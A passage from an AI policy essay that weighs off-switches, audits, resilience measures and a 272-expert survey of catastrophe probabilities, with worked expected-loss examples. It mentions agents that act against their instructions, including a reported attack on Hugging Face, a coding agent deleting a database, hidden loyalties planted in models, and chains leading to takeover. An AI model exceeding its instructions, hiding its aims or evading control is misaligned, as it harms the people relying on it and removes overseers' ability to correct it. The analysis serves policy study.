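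The plan's main strength is that the laboratories abroad would be out of his reach. They could warn other countries and help them resist his cyberattacks. They would help his own citizens less, because those citizens could use foreign models only if he failed to block them. He could also cut the domestic laboratory's budget or occupy its building, and that laboratory would have everything the others had shared by then. Sharing keeps the laboratories equal enough to defend against each other, but it can also give them all the same weakness.

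Dividing control of the switch among several holders would help. Suppose each holder would refuse a necessary shutdown 10 per cent of the time and agree to an abusive one 5 per cent of the time. If three holders decide independently and any two can act, a necessary shutdown fails about 2.8 per cent of the time and an abusive one succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. These figures don't hold if the president appoints all three holders, because their decisions would no longer be independent. One holder should therefore be a court or a foreign member of Bengio's board, even though this would slow an emergency shutdown.

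The army's own systems would still be a problem, since no president would let foreigners switch them off. Amodei has suggested that autonomous weapons should obey court orders and legislation as well as senior commanders. This would protect against a coup better than the off-switch, because it would restrain the systems the president would use in one.

### Measures said to help with everything

Some measures are supposed to avoid these conflicts. Protecting model weights stops criminals and spies from stealing a model, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. This can take a lot of work. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. But security helps prevent a seizure of power only if it also restrains the executives of the company that owns the model, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of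 an unrestricted model.

Incident reports let other companies repair the same weakness and let officials know about agents that exceed their instructions. They cost little and give nobody much new power. They don't yet help with the second tier, concentration of power, because the four areas in which Amodei wants prompt reports don't cover an executive who tries to plant a loyalty in a model or a minister who demands one. If a government is itself the problem, an agency that receives a report may not pass it on, so some reports should also go to a legislature.

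Independent audits come closest to helping with all three risks. An evaluator who watches a model's training could notice weak safeguards, a tendency to evade control or a hidden loyalty, and would only report the findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that audits work this way now. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and he sees little sign so far that audits have real consequences. Evaluators would need the right to publish their findings and would have to look for hidden loyalties, which the published lists of tests leave out.

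Resilience is a different approach, based on the assumption that dangerous AI will spread. Bernardi and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to falling costs. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They divide adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff addresses harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, and put misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

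Bernardi and colleagues apply this to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They don't apply it to a seizure of power, and one of their suggestions could make that easier. To protect elections, they propose that social media platforms verify that users are human. Depending on how platforms did this, a government could obtain a list of its critics. They also suggest spare equipment and repair plans for power stations, which don't have this drawback. These would make a city harder to blackmail by helping it keep its electricity running without AI, whether the threat came from a criminal, a president or an AI agent that nobody can switch off.

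## Ranking the risks when the evidence is uneven

Spare equipment for power stations is an easy choice because it helps whatever causes the failure. Most other measures do more against one danger than another, so a government that can't afford them all has to rank the dangers. This is hard because losses from fraud are on record, while the evidence on biological weapons is one underpowered trial and the concern about coups rests mostly on argument.

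Expert opinion is a common substitute for missing data. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository's classification.

### What 272 experts expected

The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do.

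For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to count, such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

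Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, five stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent, while concentration of power and inequality and unemployment were both at 11 per cent. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

| Category in the study | Nearest tier | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigation |
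|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | First or third | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | First | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Second | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Third | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | None | 16.6% | 7% |

These averages are too close to rank the three tiers. Only about four percentage points separate weapons and cyberattacks from AI pursuing its own goals. The 95 per cent intervals for weapons (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) and concentration of power (12.1 to 24.8 per cent) overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed.

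The experts took concentration of power more seriously than most AI safety laws do. When all of them chose up to three main concerns from the whole list, 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 per cent picked concentration of power. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five. TechTarget, a technology news site, suggests that policy follows a different order because security threats fit existing agencies and it is clear who is responsible for them, whereas power concentrates through many separate business decisions.

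### How far to trust the percentages

People who think AI is fairly safe have little reason to fill in three long surveys about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two channels they could track, and 163 took part. Others volunteered, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Asking people about their own field could add to the bias, since someone who studies AI's environmental damage probably chose the subject because it seemed serious. That category had the fewest raters but still ranked in the top five.

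The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may not be good at forecasting. Earlier research on long-range forecasts found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. But superforecasters built that record on questions with known outcomes, such as elections, and may not be as accurate about an event that has never happened.

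An average can also hide deep disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 90 per cent, the average is 9.9 per cent, though nearly all of them think a catastrophe very unlikely. Something similar seems to have happened among the 84 people who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. A rough calculation from the published interval and the size of the group gives their answers a standard deviation of nearly 30 points around an average of 21. Since nobody can answer below zero, many must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the extremes.

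Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the experts never estimated that total and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were separate and independent, a 10 per cent chance for each would imply an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under weapons or under dangerous capabilities, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

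The scale of harm is also a problem because it treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths. At the rate reported to the FBI in 2025, American losses from online crime would pass the financial threshold within five years, even if nobody died. On the same scale, a breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover is only "severe", one level below catastrophic. It reaches the top level only if democracy collapses globally or the new regime becomes permanent. The 18 per cent figure for concentration of power may therefore leave out a successful coup in a single country. It may also include inequality, because the category covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

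The figure for AI pursuing its own goals isn't an estimate of a takeover either, because an accident could in principle cost $100 billion without the AI wanting power or survival. One panellist described a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks, and said the same mistake in an aviation database would cause mayhem. The panel finished its work eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its members might give different answers now.

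MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks it cites are American guidelines on dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and count how many similar ones have failed. The AI percentages are averages of opinion and, according to the paper, not calibrated frequencies. They are a good reason to investigate a risk and take reasonable precautions, but they are weaker evidence than a dam's failure rate.

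The most useful comparison for a budget may be how far each figure fell with mitigation. The figure for competitive dynamics fell by 10 points and the one for concentration of power by only about seven, which might mean that it is easier to slow a race than to disperse power. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so each expert could imagine a different set of policies. They also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study ranks dangers but does not give a finance ministry the information it needs to choose between measures.

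### Ranking by expected loss

According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss (likelihood multiplied by impact) and to divide their efforts in proportion.

Suppose a government can afford one of three measures. All the numbers here are invented, and the unit could be millions of pounds.

- Measure A is aimed at a certain loss of 20 a year, such as routine fraud, and cuts it by a fifth. It saves 4.
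- Measure B is aimed at a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing 2,000, an expected loss of 40, and cuts that chance by a tenth. It also saves 4.
- Measure C is aimed at a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing 20,000, an expected loss of 100, and cuts that chance by a twentieth. It saves 5.

C narrowly ranks first. The danger it addresses has five times the expected loss of routine fraud, but C saves only a quarter more than the measure against fraud because it is less effective. A government that divided its budget in proportion to expected loss would spend 62.5 per cent on C's danger, which would be hard to justify if C is the best measure available against it.

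C's lead also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is the number the government knows least about. C saves 0.1 if the true probability is 0.01 per cent and 50 if it is 5 per cent. It is the best choice whenever the probability exceeds 0.4 per cent, so the government only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold. That is easier for experts to judge than the exact figure, but they may still be unable to, because their best guess of 0.5 per cent is close to the threshold.

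Averaging the guesses doesn't remove the problem. If 0.01, 0.5 and 5 per cent seem equally plausible, the average is about 1.8 per cent, and C saves about 18 on average, nearly all of which comes from the highest guess. The most worried expert therefore has far more influence on the decision than the least worried one, whether or not the most worried expert is better informed.

A larger imagined loss makes this worse. If the loss in C were a thousand times greater, C would rank above the other measures at any probability above 0.0004 per cent. Nobody can show that the risk of an unprecedented event is lower than that. A government that followed expected loss strictly could end up spending everything on whichever disaster its advisers described as the largest. It would need another rule to prevent this, such as a cap on spending for risks whose probability nobody can test.

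### Whether to wait for evidence

Waiting for better evidence avoids this problem and protects people from restrictions based on speculation. It does little harm if warnings arrive early and governments can respond quickly. Amodei takes a moderate version of this position, calling for limited rules until the evidence is stronger.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, calls the difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Governments that act early may impose unnecessary or useless measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be unprepared when harm occurs.

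The dilemma is less severe when a danger first causes incidents that people survive. Fraud causes thousands of these a year. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning about agents that break their instructions. It did fairly little harm, and governments began to respond within weeks. Researchers can run larger trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons, without waiting for an attack. Concentration of power, the second tier, is harder because a leader who means to use loyal AI systems in a coup has every reason to hide them, and the first clear evidence could be the coup itself. Waiting for proof therefore gives priority to dangers that happen often or that researchers can test in a laboratory, regardless of their size.

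Responding also takes time, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe urged governments to start on institutions early. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, agrees that this work takes years, and *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper, warns that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, although delay has its own risks. If an agency takes four years to set up and the first clear warning comes one year before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will face the danger for three years without an agency. This is a good reason to train inspectors and write reporting rules early, but not to ban a product early, because a government can usually impose a ban much faster than it can build expertise.

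The worked example gives a rough value for research. If C's three possible probabilities are equally likely, a study that settled the question would let the government choose C when the danger is real and A when it isn't, saving about 19.7 a year on average. The study would gain only about 1.3 for a government that was already going to choose C based on expected loss, but almost 16 for one that would otherwise stay with A until somebody proved the danger. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have an especially strong reason to fund research.

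### Precautions against what cannot be undone

Others would require less proof when a mistake would be permanent, as with published model weights or human extinction. A simple estimate of expected loss can miss the value of keeping an option open, because the government may know more later.

A precaution can be hard to undo too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that emergency controls on AI could permanently expand what the state can stop people from building and publishing. Delaying a medical tool can also lead to deaths. Since both taking a precaution and forgoing it may do irreversible harm, policymakers who apply the principle still need to estimate how likely each outcome is. The principle works best where a temporary precaution could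 prevent permanent harm, as with a short delay before a developer publishes a model's weights.

A government could instead look for a measure that works reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose a fourth measure, D, cuts the loss from fraud by 5 per cent, the chance of B's disaster by 3 per cent and the chance of C's disaster by 1.5 per cent. Better protection for hospital computers might have effects like these, because it helps against thieves, hostile states and runaway agents.

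| Measure | Saves if C's disaster has a 0.01% chance | Saves at 0.5% | Saves at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| D | 2.2 | 3.7 | 17.2 |

D is never the best choice, but it always saves at least about a third of what the best measure would, whereas A can fall to 8 per cent and C to under 3 per cent. Someone who trusts none of the probabilities could reasonably prefer D. D falls furthest short of the best measure if the danger turns out to be large, because the government then saves 17.2 when it could have saved 50.

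### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for policies that don't depend on knowing the probabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that society will absorb gradually, as it did earlier ones. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks.

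Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the objection that percentage estimates of AI catastrophe are not grounded in data the way insurers' figures are. An insurer can price a fire policy from records of thousands of fires. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a government that restricts people because of a 10 per cent estimate is coercing them based on a guess.

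In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They don't reject every such measure. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

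Some argue that stronger attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would depend on a single barrier that won't hold. Nuclear controls work to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government would have to restrict more and more to keep the barrier in place, and one technical advance that made training cheaper could still break it.

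Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and anybody can download them. They became important tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites. For AI, they recommend rewarding people who report security flaws, and AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended institutions. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who hadn't used a chatbot.

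These measures are close to D in the example, and the case for them is good even if AI turns out to be much more dangerous than Kapoor and Narayanan expect. But resilience depends on many public bodies acting together, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the United States does badly. Their detailed proposals also concern misuse, and offer much less against a president who controls the institutions that are supposed to be resilient.

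Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is fairly optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." People can agree on much of that work without sharing his optimism or his view of what AI is. In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that they must stay that way. Yet oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because it would be even more important for defenders to keep up if attackers could improve very quickly.

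### Whether anyone can do without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe what they consider the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. That is a reasonable way to forecast economic growth, but it is less helpful for a rare disaster, which the median outcome leaves out. In the worked example, the median outcome in any year is that C's disaster doesn't happen, but the disaster's expected loss is still five times that of fraud.

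A government that refuses to give a probability still acts as if it had one. If it aims to save as much as possible and spends its money on A, it is treating the chance of C's disaster as below 0.4 per cent. Writing the figure down at least lets other people challenge it, but doesn't make it reliable. A minister who quotes "17 per cent" without mentioning the disagreement behind it may mislead people more than one who admits to not knowing.

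A forecast of an AI takeover is especially fragile because it depends on a chain of assumptions. Somebody has to build a capable enough system, the system has to acquire a harmful aim and get an opportunity to act, people have to miss the signs, and their attempts to stop it have to fail. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent for each step, it is about 33 per cent. Two people who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold.

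The chain can also make a takeover look less likely than it is. The steps are related, since a system able to take control would probably also be better at hiding its intentions, and anyone who treats them as independent will multiply figures that are too low. Several routes may also lead to the same result. Four independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 11 per cent. Setting out the steps lets people revise them one at a time. The attack on Hugging Face should raise anyone's estimate of how likely agents are to act against instructions, but it is much less informative about whether they would try to keep control.

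Published estimates vary even more widely, partly because they concern different events. The Delphi panel put the probability of AI pursuing its own goals and causing a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17 per cent without mitigation and 9 per cent with it. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the same year. Saeri and colleagues also cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. None of these is the probability of a takeover, since a system could cause a catastrophe without taking control, or take control without killing everyone.

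The panel members' reasons differed as widely as their numbers. One expected AI agents to complete tasks by 2030 that would take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought that an undetected misaligned system could then carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing limited damage by pursuing profit or user engagement too single-mindedly. A third denied that AI has goals of its own, and attributed the harm to human values that the models absorb. Longer-running tests of agents could help settle the dispute between the first two, who predict different kinds of failure. The third may disagree with them about the cause of the harm but not about what the systems will do.

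Resilience is least useful to people who think extinction has a substantial probability. A hospital can restore its records after an attack and a country can hold another election after a failed coup, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Anyone who wants to fund extinction prevention as well as recovery from smaller disasters has to argue that extinction is likely enough to justify the cost.
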